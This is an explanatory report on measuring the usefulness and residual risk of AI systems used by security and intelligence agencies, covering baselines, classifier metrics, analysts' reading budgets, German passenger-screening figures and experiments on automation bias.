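# Measuring the usefulness and residual risk of AI systems in national security

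## What do usefulness and residual risk mean for a security agency?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort reports, recognise objects in imagery, advise staff and, in some cases, pick out targets. An agency considering such a system needs more than the developer's accuracy figure to estimate its usefulness and residual risk. Usefulness is how much the system improves a mission's results compared with doing the work without it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the agency has applied safeguards.

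The US Department of Defense alone has several hundred AI applications whose usefulness and residual risk it could estimate. It had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to officials quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so the figure doesn't measure the applications' size or worth. The best-known example is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Others include automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. In January 2026 the department told its staff to use metrics that assess what new AI capabilities do for the mission. Six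 of ten project officials whom GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### A decision about incoming reports

An intelligence unit receives 1,000 reports a day and has time to read 200 (the unit and its numbers are illustrative). About 50 of the 1,000 are relevant to its mission, so the base rate, the share of all cases that contain what is being looked for, is 5 per cent. The analysts choose what to open by sender and subject line, and find 20 of the 50. A vendor offers a tool that ranks the reports by likely relevance. In a trial, analysts who read the tool's top 200 find 35.

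On these figures, the tool's usefulness is 15 more relevant reports a day for the same reading time. That number depends on the baseline, meaning the people, tools and procedures that would do the work without the AI system. If the vendor had compared the tool with opening 200 reports at random, which would turn up about 10 relevant ones, the gain would have looked like 25. The baseline can also be another way of spending the money, since a tool can improve on current practice and still be less useful than two more linguists. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study, point out that an agency might do better to spend its money on people with language and cultural expertise than on an algorithm that sifts social media.

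The baseline also depends on how much material there is to review. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2017 that working by hand through the commercial satellite imagery he expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts. Without a machine, realistically, nobody would look at most of those images. But Ish and colleagues note that an analyst who follows a few high-value members of a terrorist group may not have too much material to read, and a tool for that analyst has to be compared with careful reading.

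The tool in the illustration makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong alarm, here an irrelevant report near the top of the list, which wastes analysts' reading time. A false negative is a missed case, here a relevant report so far down that nobody opens it. The unit now misses 15 relevant reports a day instead of 30, which is plainly better, though the 15 may include some that an analyst would have caught from the sender's name. If a machine is the only thing that processes most of the incoming material, analysts also have to decide how to interpret a lack of results. The absence of supporting imagery counts against an assessment only to the extent that the system would have found such imagery had it existed.

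### Performance and effectiveness

Ish and colleagues use "performance" to mean how well a system completes a narrowly defined task and "effectiveness" to mean whether it achieves the goals behind that task. In their example of a self-driving car, the vision system's performance is how often it recognises a stop sign, and its effectiveness is measured by how often the car fails to stop at one.

The standard metrics all measure performance. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, recall is the share of real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In the illustration, the tool's recall is 70 per cent (35 of 50) and the precision of its top 200 is 17.5 per cent (35 of 200). An evaluator who saw only the precision figure might reject a tool that produces a 75 per cent increase in the number of relevant reports read. Ish and colleagues write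 that there is no clear "exchange rate" between accuracy and mission success, so no level of accuracy is sufficient in itself. Different metrics can also rank the same two systems differently. The choice of metric matters early because engineers tune a system to whichever one the customer names.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines effectiveness similarly, as the extent to which a system attains its goals, or the degree to which one can expect it to meet specific mission requirements. The paper comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Its definition contains no baseline, so a system could satisfy every written requirement and leave the unit no better off, because the requirements were modest or the staff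 already met them. Usefulness, as the term is used here, adds a comparison with a baseline.

Their definition of assurance covers both usefulness and risk. An agency has assurance when it has grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system, used for the purposes and in the conditions set for it, will do what it is meant to do and will not bring "unacceptable risks" at any point in its life. They set no figure for "sufficient" or "unacceptable" and leave both to the people responsible for each system. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US body that Congress created in 2018, also left open how much confidence in the machine is enough in a given circumstance.

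Intelligence agencies can rarely measure an AI system's final effect on national security. The system's output feeds an assessment, the assessment informs a decision, and the decision may or may not change the country's security. A company such as Netflix could plausibly trace its recommendations through to customer retention and revenue. To do the same, an intelligence agency would have to know what would have happened had policymakers acted differently. Agencies therefore use indirect measures. In 2016, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described judging collection programmes by their fit with official priorities, how often finished intelligence products cited their reports, and how valuable readers thought them. Ish and colleagues object that such measures capture consumer satisfaction rather than impact, but they also assess how well a system supports the next step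 in the process.

### RAND's four functions

The next step depends on what the system does. Ish and colleagues divide AI support for intelligence into four functions, and find that evaluators can measure impact for only two of them without first settling what intelligence contributes to national security.

| Function | Example | What an error does | Direct measure of impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation support | Sorts reports by official priority and tracks which priorities lack coverage | Distorts decisions about which programmes to expand or cut | No |
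| Automated analysis | Transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted communications | Gives readers a false picture of the world | No |
| Information prioritization | Flags reports for an analyst on the basis of past interests | Wastes reading time or leaves a useful item unread | Yes |
| Collection support | Uses intercepted signals to direct imaging of a target | Points a sensor at the wrong place | Yes |

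Information prioritization allocates analysts' scarce hours, and collection support allocates sensors'. An agency can count what those hours produce, whether useful items found or useful reporting gathered, which is why Ish and colleagues could build a mathematical model for prioritization. The "yes" in the table still needs a qualification, because somebody has to define a useful item, and in practice the definition will probably rest on what analysts perceive to be useful. For the other two functions, an agency can set minimum standards, such as holding a machine-written report to the rules that already apply to human analysts, but the value of meeting those standards remains unmeasured.

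The scheme has limits, which its designers acknowledge. It follows consequences only one step downstream, so it would not reveal that a faster image-sorting tool merely moves the backlog to the experts who interpret the images. It cannot compare investments in different streams of intelligence. It also assumes that nobody is attacking the system, which few security agencies can comfortably assume.

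The categories apply to functions, and one product may perform several. Ish and colleagues describe an imaginary digital assistant that tells an analyst how often governments fall in similar circumstances (automated analysis), mentions a new report (information prioritization) and tells her that her accuracy has slipped (evaluation support). If it also turned her questions into orders for new collection, it would perform all four functions. To evaluate the assistant, an agency would need a separate measure for each function, and a good result on one would be no evidence about the others.

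### Why matching human performance is not enough

A common shortcut is to approve a system once it performs as well as the people it replaces. Ish and colleagues accept this as a reasonable minimum only when a system takes over an existing task to save time and nothing else changes, because the agency already tolerates that error rate. They find the standard inadequate in other situations, for some reasons that call for a stricter standard and others that call for a more lenient one.

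Requiring a machine to be better than people in every sense is too strict in one respect. The machine must produce both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so one that halves the misses but slightly increases the false alarms fails, even where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

In another respect it is too lax, because equal error rates can hide different errors. People may struggle with poorly lit images of vehicles while a machine struggles with crowded ones. If the crowded images are the important ones, an equal average hides the machine's worse performance where it matters. Replacing people with machines also probably increases exposure to hacking, though it may reduce exposure to a pandemic. And people learn things while doing a task that they use elsewhere, which comparing error rates does not measure.

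A machine that errs no more often than a person can also do more harm, because it handles more cases. Ish and colleagues imagine an office that checks intelligence products for objectivity, where a low mark harms the author, who may appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human reviewers sample 1,000 sound products a year and wrongly mark down 2 per cent, or 20. A "human equivalent" machine with the same error rate that reviews all 20,000 sound products will wrongly mark down 400. If all the wrongly marked authors appeal and the appeals office wrongly rejects one in ten, 40 authors a year will suffer an undeserved penalty instead of 2.

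Even where the standard fits, it sets only a minimum. It does not measure how much the system improves the unit's results, which requires a comparison with the baseline.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Kapusta and colleagues define risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and its probability, following the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm, and a mishap is an event, or series of events, that results in harm. In the reports example, the hazard might be that the tool ranks messages in an unfamiliar dialect too low. The mishap would be that a warning in that dialect goes unread and an attack succeeds.

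In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a mishap ends in unintentional death, injury or illness, or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. Kapusta and colleagues replace that list with "harm", which includes undesirable effects on society and on mission outcomes. This change matters for information systems because a misleading summary now counts even though it injures nobody directly. The wider definition also makes double counting easy, since a missed report can appear both as lost usefulness and as a harm that the tool caused. One consistent practice is to count ordinary misses only against usefulness and to reserve risk for consequences that a count of reports does not capture, such as the unread warning.

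Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard, and it stays fixed as a point of reference. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Suppose the unit first expects to miss one serious warning a year because of the dialect problem. It then has analysts open 20 low-ranked reports each day, chosen from those in unfamiliar dialects, and estimates that this cuts the expected misses to one in ten years. The probability has fallen and the severity has not. The safeguard also takes a tenth of the unit's reading time, so some of the tool's usefulness has gone to pay for it. (These numbers are invented as well.)

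The Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000) required programmes to report residual mishap risk to the appropriate authority, which had to accept it. The 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk". Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new definitions, gave two reasons: the older concept required acceptance at only one point, whereas policy since 2007 had required it before any exposure to a known hazard, and it encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for further reductions. Kapusta and colleagues still write of known residual risks, but Rodriguez's objections are sound, especially for software that changes after delivery. An estimate of residual risk applies only to one version of a system in one set of operating conditions, meaning the mix of inputs, users, places and opponents it meets in service.

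### Chance and ignorance

Kapusta and colleagues separate known residual risks from the risks that arise from an incomplete understanding of them. The distinction rests on two kinds of uncertainty. One is random variation, which would remain even if the agency knew the true error rates. The other is a lack of knowledge about those rates or how to model them, which more evidence could reduce.

More testing can remove only some of the uncertainty about a system's performance, as an example from Ish and colleagues shows. A system that looks for tanks labels 72 of 100 test images correctly, but on a test set of millions it would be right 67.5 per cent of the time. An agency that has seen only the first test doesn't know this, but a larger test would give it a better estimate. By the usual formula for sampling error, the result from 10,000 images would normally be within one percentage point of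 the true rate. Even if the agency knew the true rate, the number of correct labels in each batch of 100 images would still vary, falling between about 58 and 77 in nineteen batches out of twenty. No further testing narrows that range, so the agency has to plan for it, for example by having enough staff to check the output when more labels than usual are wrong.

More test data reduces uncertainty about a system only if the data are of the right kind. The sampling formula assumes that test images resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Ish and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail if no pictures of one of the adversary's tank models were available for the test, or if the adversary fields a new model a year later. A million more images of the other tanks would make the measured accuracy very precise, but the agency would still know nothing about how the system handles the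 missing model.

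## How is the usefulness of a system that flags information measured?

Evaluators begin by counting a system's right and wrong labels. A system that flags information is a binary classifier, meaning it makes a yes-or-no decision about each item, such as whether an email is spam, an image contains a tank, or a report deserves an analyst's time. Four outcomes are possible, because the system either flags an item or doesn't, and the item either is or isn't what the agency wants.

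Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports a day, 100 of them useful, and its analysts have time to read 500. Suppose also that a broad filter flags 90 per cent of the useful reports and 2 per cent of the others.

| | Useful | Not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 1,998 (false positives) | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 97,902 (true negatives) | 97,912 |
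| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The filter flags nearly all the useful reports, but it also produces 22 false alarms for every correct one and flags four times as many reports as the analysts can read. A strict filter flags only 60 per cent of the useful reports and 0.4 per cent of the others. That makes 60 true positives and about 400 false positives, or about 460 flagged reports in total, compared with none for an idle filter.

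### The standard metrics

In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the numbers of true and false positives and true and false negatives.

| Metric | Formula | Broad filter | Strict filter | Idle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 4.3% | 13% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
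| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

Specificity is the percentage of useless reports that the system correctly leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the percentage of useless reports that it wrongly flags, which equals 100 per cent minus the specificity. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either of them is low.

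The idle filter has the highest accuracy of the three because it is right about all 99,900 useless reports. The same thing can happen with any rare target. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile warning system at a base that is seldom attacked. The system is correctly silent during the many quiet hours, which can raise its accuracy and hide poor performance during an attack.

The base rate also explains why the broad filter's precision is so low when its false positive rate is only 2 per cent. Two per cent of 99,900 useless reports is a far larger number than 90 per cent of 100 useful ones. Writing r for the base rate, the general formula is:

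precision = (recall × r) / (recall × r + false positive rate × (1 − r))

If 1 per cent of reports were useful instead of 0.1 per cent, the same filter's precision would be 31 per cent. In a trial with a test set built so that half the reports were useful, it would be 98 per cent. A vendor could truthfully quote 98 per cent to an agency whose analysts would then find that 24 of every 25 flagged reports were useless. Recall and specificity don't depend on the base rate, as long as the useful and useless reports in the trial resemble those in service, so an agency can take them from a trial and calculate precision for its own incoming material.

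### The preference behind a metric

A binary classifier's performance takes two numbers to describe. The four counts in the first table must add up to the number of reports, and the two counts for useful reports must add up to 100 whichever filter is used, so only two counts can vary independently. Recall and specificity are a common pair of measures. A system that is better on both is the better system. The broad filter has higher recall and the strict filter has higher specificity, so choosing between them requires deciding how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm.

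Anyone who ranks systems by a single metric has already decided how to weigh misses against false alarms, as Ish and colleagues point out. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad. Balanced accuracy gives more weight to whatever is rarer, and at a base rate of 0.1 per cent it counts one useful report as heavily as 999 useless ones. The strict filter therefore scores higher on accuracy, and the broad one scores higher on balanced accuracy. The strict filter also scores higher on F1, but the preference behind that metric is harder to state, since it is difficult to say what a rise of 0.01 in F1 does for a mission.

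An agency that ranks systems without naming a metric is still using one. Ish and colleagues cite a theorem from microeconomics which implies that any consistent ranking of systems is equivalent to some single metric, provided that the ranking favours higher recall and specificity and has no sudden jumps. If officials rank systems by instinct, the engineers don't know what the metric is and so can't design for it.

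### Putting a value on each outcome

The agency can make its preference explicit with a cost model. The agency gives each of the four outcomes a value, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm, multiplies each value by the share of items with that outcome, and adds up the results. The system with the highest total is the best. Accuracy is the special case in which each right label is worth 1 and each wrong label 0.

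Suppose a false alarm causes the agency a loss of one unit, a miss causes a loss of v units, a correct label causes no loss, and someone acts on every flag. The daily loss is then 1,998 + 10v with the broad filter, about 400 + 40v with the strict filter, and 100v with the idle filter. If a miss is less than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should flag nothing. If it is between about 7 and 53 times as bad, the agency should use the strict filter, and above that the broad one.

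Businesses can often assign a value to each outcome. For a system that picks which people to show an advertisement, a false positive loses the price of the advertisement, and a true positive earns the profit on the sale minus that price. True and false negatives are worth nothing, because no advertisement appears and no sale follows. The total is the expected profit before subtracting the cost of the system itself.

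Ish and colleagues doubt that this works for intelligence. A false alarm from the missile warning system disrupts the base's normal work while people prepare for an attack, whereas a missed attack kills people and destroys equipment. They argue that these losses can't be added together because they are in different units. This objection applies most strongly to calculating a precise total. To use the break-even figures above, an agency needs to decide only whether it would accept 53 false alarms to avoid one miss. But it would still have to weigh lives against working hours, and two reasonable commanders could do that very differently.

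The calculation also assumes that someone can act on every flag, but the agency in the illustration can read only 500 of the 2,088 reports the broad filter flags each day.

### Analysts' time as the budget

Ish and colleagues treat false positives and false negatives differently so that they don't have to assign a value to the harm of a miss. False positives use up analysts' fixed reading time. For false negatives, their model predicts how many useful items analysts will find, and therefore how many they will miss, for each amount of time they spend reading.

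The model's inputs are the number of items that arrive (N), the base rate (r), the number of items the analysts can read (M), and the system's recall and false positive rate. The calculation has three steps.

1. Work out how many items the system flags: F = N × [recall × r + false positive rate × (1 − r)].
2. If the analysts can read no more than the system flags (M ≤ F), they choose at random among the flagged items. The expected number of useful items found is precision × M.
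3. If they can read more than that (M > F), they read everything flagged and then pick at random from the rest. They find recall × r × N useful items among the flagged ones, plus (M − F) × the share of unflagged items that are useful.

The broad filter flags 2,088 reports, so the second step applies, and the analysts find about 22 useful reports (4.3 per cent of the 500 they read). The strict filter flags about 460, so the third step applies. The analysts find all 60 useful reports it flagged, and the 40 further reports they have time to read will almost certainly contain nothing useful. With no filter, analysts reading 500 random reports a day would find one useful report every two days.

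On these assumptions, the strict filter finds nearly three times as many useful reports as the broad one, despite its much lower recall. But if the analysts can read more than about 1,400 reports a day, the broad filter finds more, and at 2,088 it finds 90 compared with 61 for the strict filter. Recall, precision and F1 don't account for how many reports the analysts can read, so each would rank the two filters the same way at any staffing level.

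Plotting the number of useful items found against the number read gives two straight lines. The first rises steeply as analysts read the flagged items, and it is straight because each of these items has the same chance of being useful. The second rises slowly as they read the unflagged items. Higher precision makes the first line steeper, and higher recall raises the point where the two lines meet.

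Ish and colleagues illustrate the model with two notional systems. An imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time for 100. Working at random, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. System 1 has a recall of 62 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and it raises the yield to three useful images a day. System 2 has a recall of 10 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and it yields one a day. System 2 is nonetheless the more accurate of the two, at 99 per cent against 98. (A system that flagged nothing would beat both, at 99.9 per cent.)

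The agency could instead use either system to save time. The analyst would need to look at only 3.3 images a day with System 1, or 10 with System 2, to match the old rate of one useful image every ten days. The agency could also save some time and still find more. If the analyst looked at 50 images a day with System 1, they would find about 1.5 useful images a day, fifteen times the old rate for half the work.

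The model assumes that unaided analysts choose what to open at random, which exaggerates the gain. Analysts usually have some idea of what is worth opening, as did the unit that chose reports by sender and subject line. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false in practice and say they made it to simplify the mathematics. It affects the comparison with unaided work more than the comparison between two systems, so an agency can use the model to choose between products but should measure its own baseline.

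### Choosing the threshold

Many classifiers score each item and flag those above a threshold. Ish and colleagues describe a spam filter that gives a crude phishing email a score of 0.99 and a more sophisticated one 0.55. The filter marks both as spam with the threshold at 0.5, but would let the sophisticated one through at 0.6. Lowering the threshold raises recall and reduces specificity, so the broad and strict filters in the illustration could be a single product at two settings.

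Ish and colleagues find that the best threshold is usually the one where the system flags exactly as many items as the analysts can read. If it flags more, the analysts choose at random from a pool that includes weaker candidates. If it flags fewer, they finish the pool early and work the rest of the day without the system's help. At the best threshold, the share of useful items found equals the system's recall.

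The appendix to their study shows when this holds. Let λ be the share of items that the system flags and μ the share that analysts can read. If the system flags more than analysts can read, they find a share of the useful items equal to recall × μ/λ. If it flags fewer, they find 1 − (1 − recall) × (1 − μ)/(1 − λ). The proof assumes that recall rises with λ at a decreasing rate, so each further batch of flagged items contains a smaller share of useful ones than the last. The first expression then falls as λ increases and the second rises, so the share found is largest when λ equals μ. A system whose scores rank items sensibly will meet the condition, and engineers have methods for repairing one that fails it at some values of λ.

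In the illustration, the broad filter finds only 22 useful reports because the analysts pick 500 of its 2,088 flags at random. If the filter can show them the 500 highest-scoring flags instead, they will probably find many more, though its recall at the broad setting isn't enough to work out how many. An agency should therefore ask a vendor for recall at the number of reports its analysts can read. Because a threshold set for ten analysts will be wrong for six, it should ask again whenever that number changes.

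The choice of threshold can greatly affect how many useful items reviewers find. Ish and colleagues trained a demonstration classifier on pairs of questions from the website Quora. When reviewers could read 40 per cent of the items, they found between 40 per cent of the useful ones, which is no better than chance, and nearly all of them, depending on the threshold. With the best threshold, they could find roughly 90 per cent of the useful items by reading only 20 per cent of the total. These results are encouraging, but the analysis set the share of useful items at 15 per cent. For the agency with 100 useful reports in 100,000, the share is 0.1 per cent, so at least 80 per cent of the 500 reports read each day would be useless even with perfect sorting.

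### Germany's checks on air passengers

Few security agencies publish counts of what their screening systems flag. Germany is an exception, because its federal government (Bundesregierung) answers written questions from members of parliament about air passenger data. Airlines send booking data to a unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which automatically compares the data with German and European police databases. It compares people by first name, surname and date of birth, and documents by number, type and nationality, according to the government's August 2019 answer, *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*.

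The unit also checks the data against patterns meant to pick out suspicious travel. Police and customs officers write these patterns from what they know of offenders' methods, including some features that raise suspicion and others that lower it, as the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland* explained in August 2022. The system therefore uses matches and written rules, with no sign of machine learning in the published answers. False alarms would be calculated the same way if it did use machine learning.

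In 2025 the system processed data on 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers once per trip. The databases produced 242,427 matches and the patterns produced 4,615. BKA staff checked every match and forwarded 100,406 as confirmed, according to the Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). About 41 per cent of the matches were therefore correct, and staff discarded about 147,000. The false positive rate was only 0.08 per cent, or about one false alarm for every 1,200 passengers, but most matches were still wrong because so few passengers are the subject of a police alert.

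| Year | Automatic matches | Unit counted | Confirmed cases | Confirmed as share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 237,700 | Hits | 24,561 | 10% |
| 2021 | 309,696 | Hits | 46,958 | 15% |
| 2022 | 441,608 (databases only) | Hits | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2023 | 383,778 | Hits | 68,856 | 18% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | Cases | 89,982 | 42% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | Cases | 100,406 | 41% |

A change in the unit of counting may entirely explain why the system's apparent precision more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. One passenger on one flight can set off several hits. The Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, which covers 2023, counted each hit separately, whereas the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) grouped them into cases for 2024. Confirmed hits were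 already counted as cases before 2024, so the percentages up to 2023 are too low.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct match. The 41 per cent figure counts matches that BKA staff confirmed and passed on. A stricter test also requires the police to meet the passenger at the airport and establish that he or she is the person named in the alert. This happened 12,819 times in 2025, or in about 5 per cent of all cases, and led to 5,408 targeted checks, 2,848 inquiries into a person's whereabouts, 2,549 covert checks or observations, 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry. If only arrests count, the figure drops to 0.6 per cent. The 5 and 0.6 per cent figures exclude any results from 76,204 forwarded alerts about property, such as identity documents, because the Bundesregierung has not evaluated them.

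The headline of heise online's *BKA*, a German news report on the 2024 figures, made the system look even weaker by comparing 1,525 arrests with 548 million records. Those records described 153.7 million passengers, because airlines send data on the same traveller several times, and only some alerts are meant to lead to an arrest.

None of these answers includes recall. To calculate it, the BKA would need to know how many people with a police alert against them flew without setting off a match, perhaps under a false name. The airlines connected to the system carry about 91 per cent of passengers, and the law doesn't cover private flights. The published counts also don't show how many of the pattern cases staff confirmed. Pattern matching is closer than name matching to what an AI system would do, but outsiders can't tell from these counts whether it works well.

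In terms of the model from Ish and colleagues, the BKA has enough staff to read everything the system flags. Extra false positives take up staff time, but they don't crowd out real matches as they would for the agency in the illustration. The unit had 100 filled posts in 2026, or about 2,500 cases a year per post, though not everyone there necessarily checks matches.

The system's usefulness depends on how many of these people the police would have found anyway. In 2019 the German government argued that matches were especially valuable on flights within the Schengen area, because there are normally no border checks and the police would otherwise have missed the alerts. A count of arrests on such flights would be good evidence. The government reported 616 arrests on flights within the European Union, a slightly different group, for both 2023 and 2024. In 2026 it told parliament that it keeps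 no statistics on arrests of passengers arriving on these flights. The repeated figure may be a coincidence or a copying error, so it is weak evidence. The government also said in 2019 that it did not systematically record whether matches helped prevent or prosecute crimes.

### Unequal value, uncertain labels and missed items

The time-budget model gives every useful item equal value, although Ish and colleagues acknowledge that one report may be critical and another merely informative. Suppose that 5 of the 100 useful reports in the illustration warn of an attack, and that the strict filter misses all 5. It still finds 60 useful reports and ranks higher under the model than a broad filter that would have flagged the warnings. An agency can reduce this problem by measuring recall separately for the kinds of report it most fears missing, but there will be few examples of each kind, so the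 estimates will be rough.

Reading time varies too, because a long technical document takes longer than a two-line message and analysts have less time for either on a busy day. The model also assumes that items arrive in batches and that analysts choose what to read from each day's batch. This suits a queue of reports or images but not an intrusion alarm on a computer network, which has to go off whenever the system detects something.

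Labelling reports as "useful" causes more problems, because the label depends on an analyst's judgement. When useful reports are rare, even a few labelling errors can spoil a test. If the people who label the 100,000 test reports wrongly mark one in a thousand of the useless ones as useful, they add about 100 false examples to the 100 real ones, and a perfect filter would appear to have a recall of 50 per cent. A filter that learns from past ratings will also find more of what analysts already value. If they have been ignoring a kind of report that matters, the filter will score better on the test by ignoring it too. Having two analysts label the same reports independently would expose careless errors but not a blind spot they share.

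The agency most needs to know how many useful items the system misses, but this is also the hardest number to obtain once the system is in use. Analysts see the false positives every day, when they open flagged reports and find nothing, but they seldom open the unflagged ones. With the strict filter, 40 useful reports lie among about 99,500 unflagged ones. If analysts spent a whole day checking 500 of those at random, they would most likely find no useful reports, and the same would be true if the filter had missed 10 or 80.

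A check that takes less of the analysts' time is to slip reports known to be useful into the daily flow and count how many the system flags. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of report that someone thought to include.

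## Do people perform better with the system than without it?

The calculations for flagging tools assume that analysts recognise a useful report when they open it, and that the tool changes only which reports they open. But analysts who trust the ranking may skim lower-ranked reports, and those who distrust it may keep choosing reports by sender. Systems that advise people depend even more on their users, because a recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it. To learn whether such a system improves a unit's work, an agency has to test the people and the system together.

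### Designing the comparison

A sound trial compares three ways of doing the same tasks: people with their usual tools, the AI system alone, and people using the AI system. The system's usefulness is how much better people perform with it than without it. Comparing the AI system alone with people using it shows whether human review improves its output, which an agency needs to know if it counts that review as a safeguard.

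The organisers should assign people to groups at random. If volunteers get the new tool, they may do better because they are keener or more skilled. If there are few staff, each person can work both with and without the tool, on different scenarios. Half start with the tool and half without it, so that the effects of practice roughly cancel out.

Whoever scores the results should not know which group produced them. This matters most for outcomes that call for judgement, such as whether a plan is workable. Machine-written plans often look different from human ones, so the organisers may need to put all the plans into one format before scoring.

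The results should also include people who had the tool and didn't use it. The War Zone article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an earlier test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Leaving him out would make the assistant look more useful than it was.

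### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews defaulted to the automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

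An evaluator can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the system's advice, and letting them change their answer. Over-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right switch to wrong advice, and under-reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong reject right advice. Cases where the person and the system already agree don't count towards either rate.

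Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Working alone they get 800 right, the AI gets 850 right, and their errors are unrelated. In 170 cases only the AI is right, and in 120 only the analyst is. The change in the number of right answers is then:

170 × (1 − under-reliance) − 120 × over-reliance

| Reject right advice | Accept wrong advice | Right answers with AI |
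|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 895 |
| 60% | 40% | 820 |
| 80% | 60% | 762 |

The same system can therefore help or harm, depending on who uses it. The analysts score 820 with the system, which is better than they would do alone but worse than the AI would do without them, since an analyst who accepted every recommendation would score 850.

In a 2007 review of experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no aid. The estimate is an average over many tasks, so it can't serve as a pass mark for every task. A novice who is right half the time would do better by following an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time, while an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time would do worse by blindly following one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

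### Identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had supposedly completed extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right.

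People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, over-reliance among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among the experienced. But the figures combine switches after right and wrong advice, and about half the advice was right, so the low rate among experienced people could mean that they resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice.

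Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and they analysed right and wrong advice separately. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. They estimated rates of about 8 and 18 per cent when they counted only the trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

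This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training reduces automation bias. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and only 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed it. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public managed 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores addresses part of this problem, though five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

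The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But if the advice was correct in about half the trials, that figure would mean people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who had no need to change their answer because it was already right. The rate of under-reliance in either group is therefore unknown.

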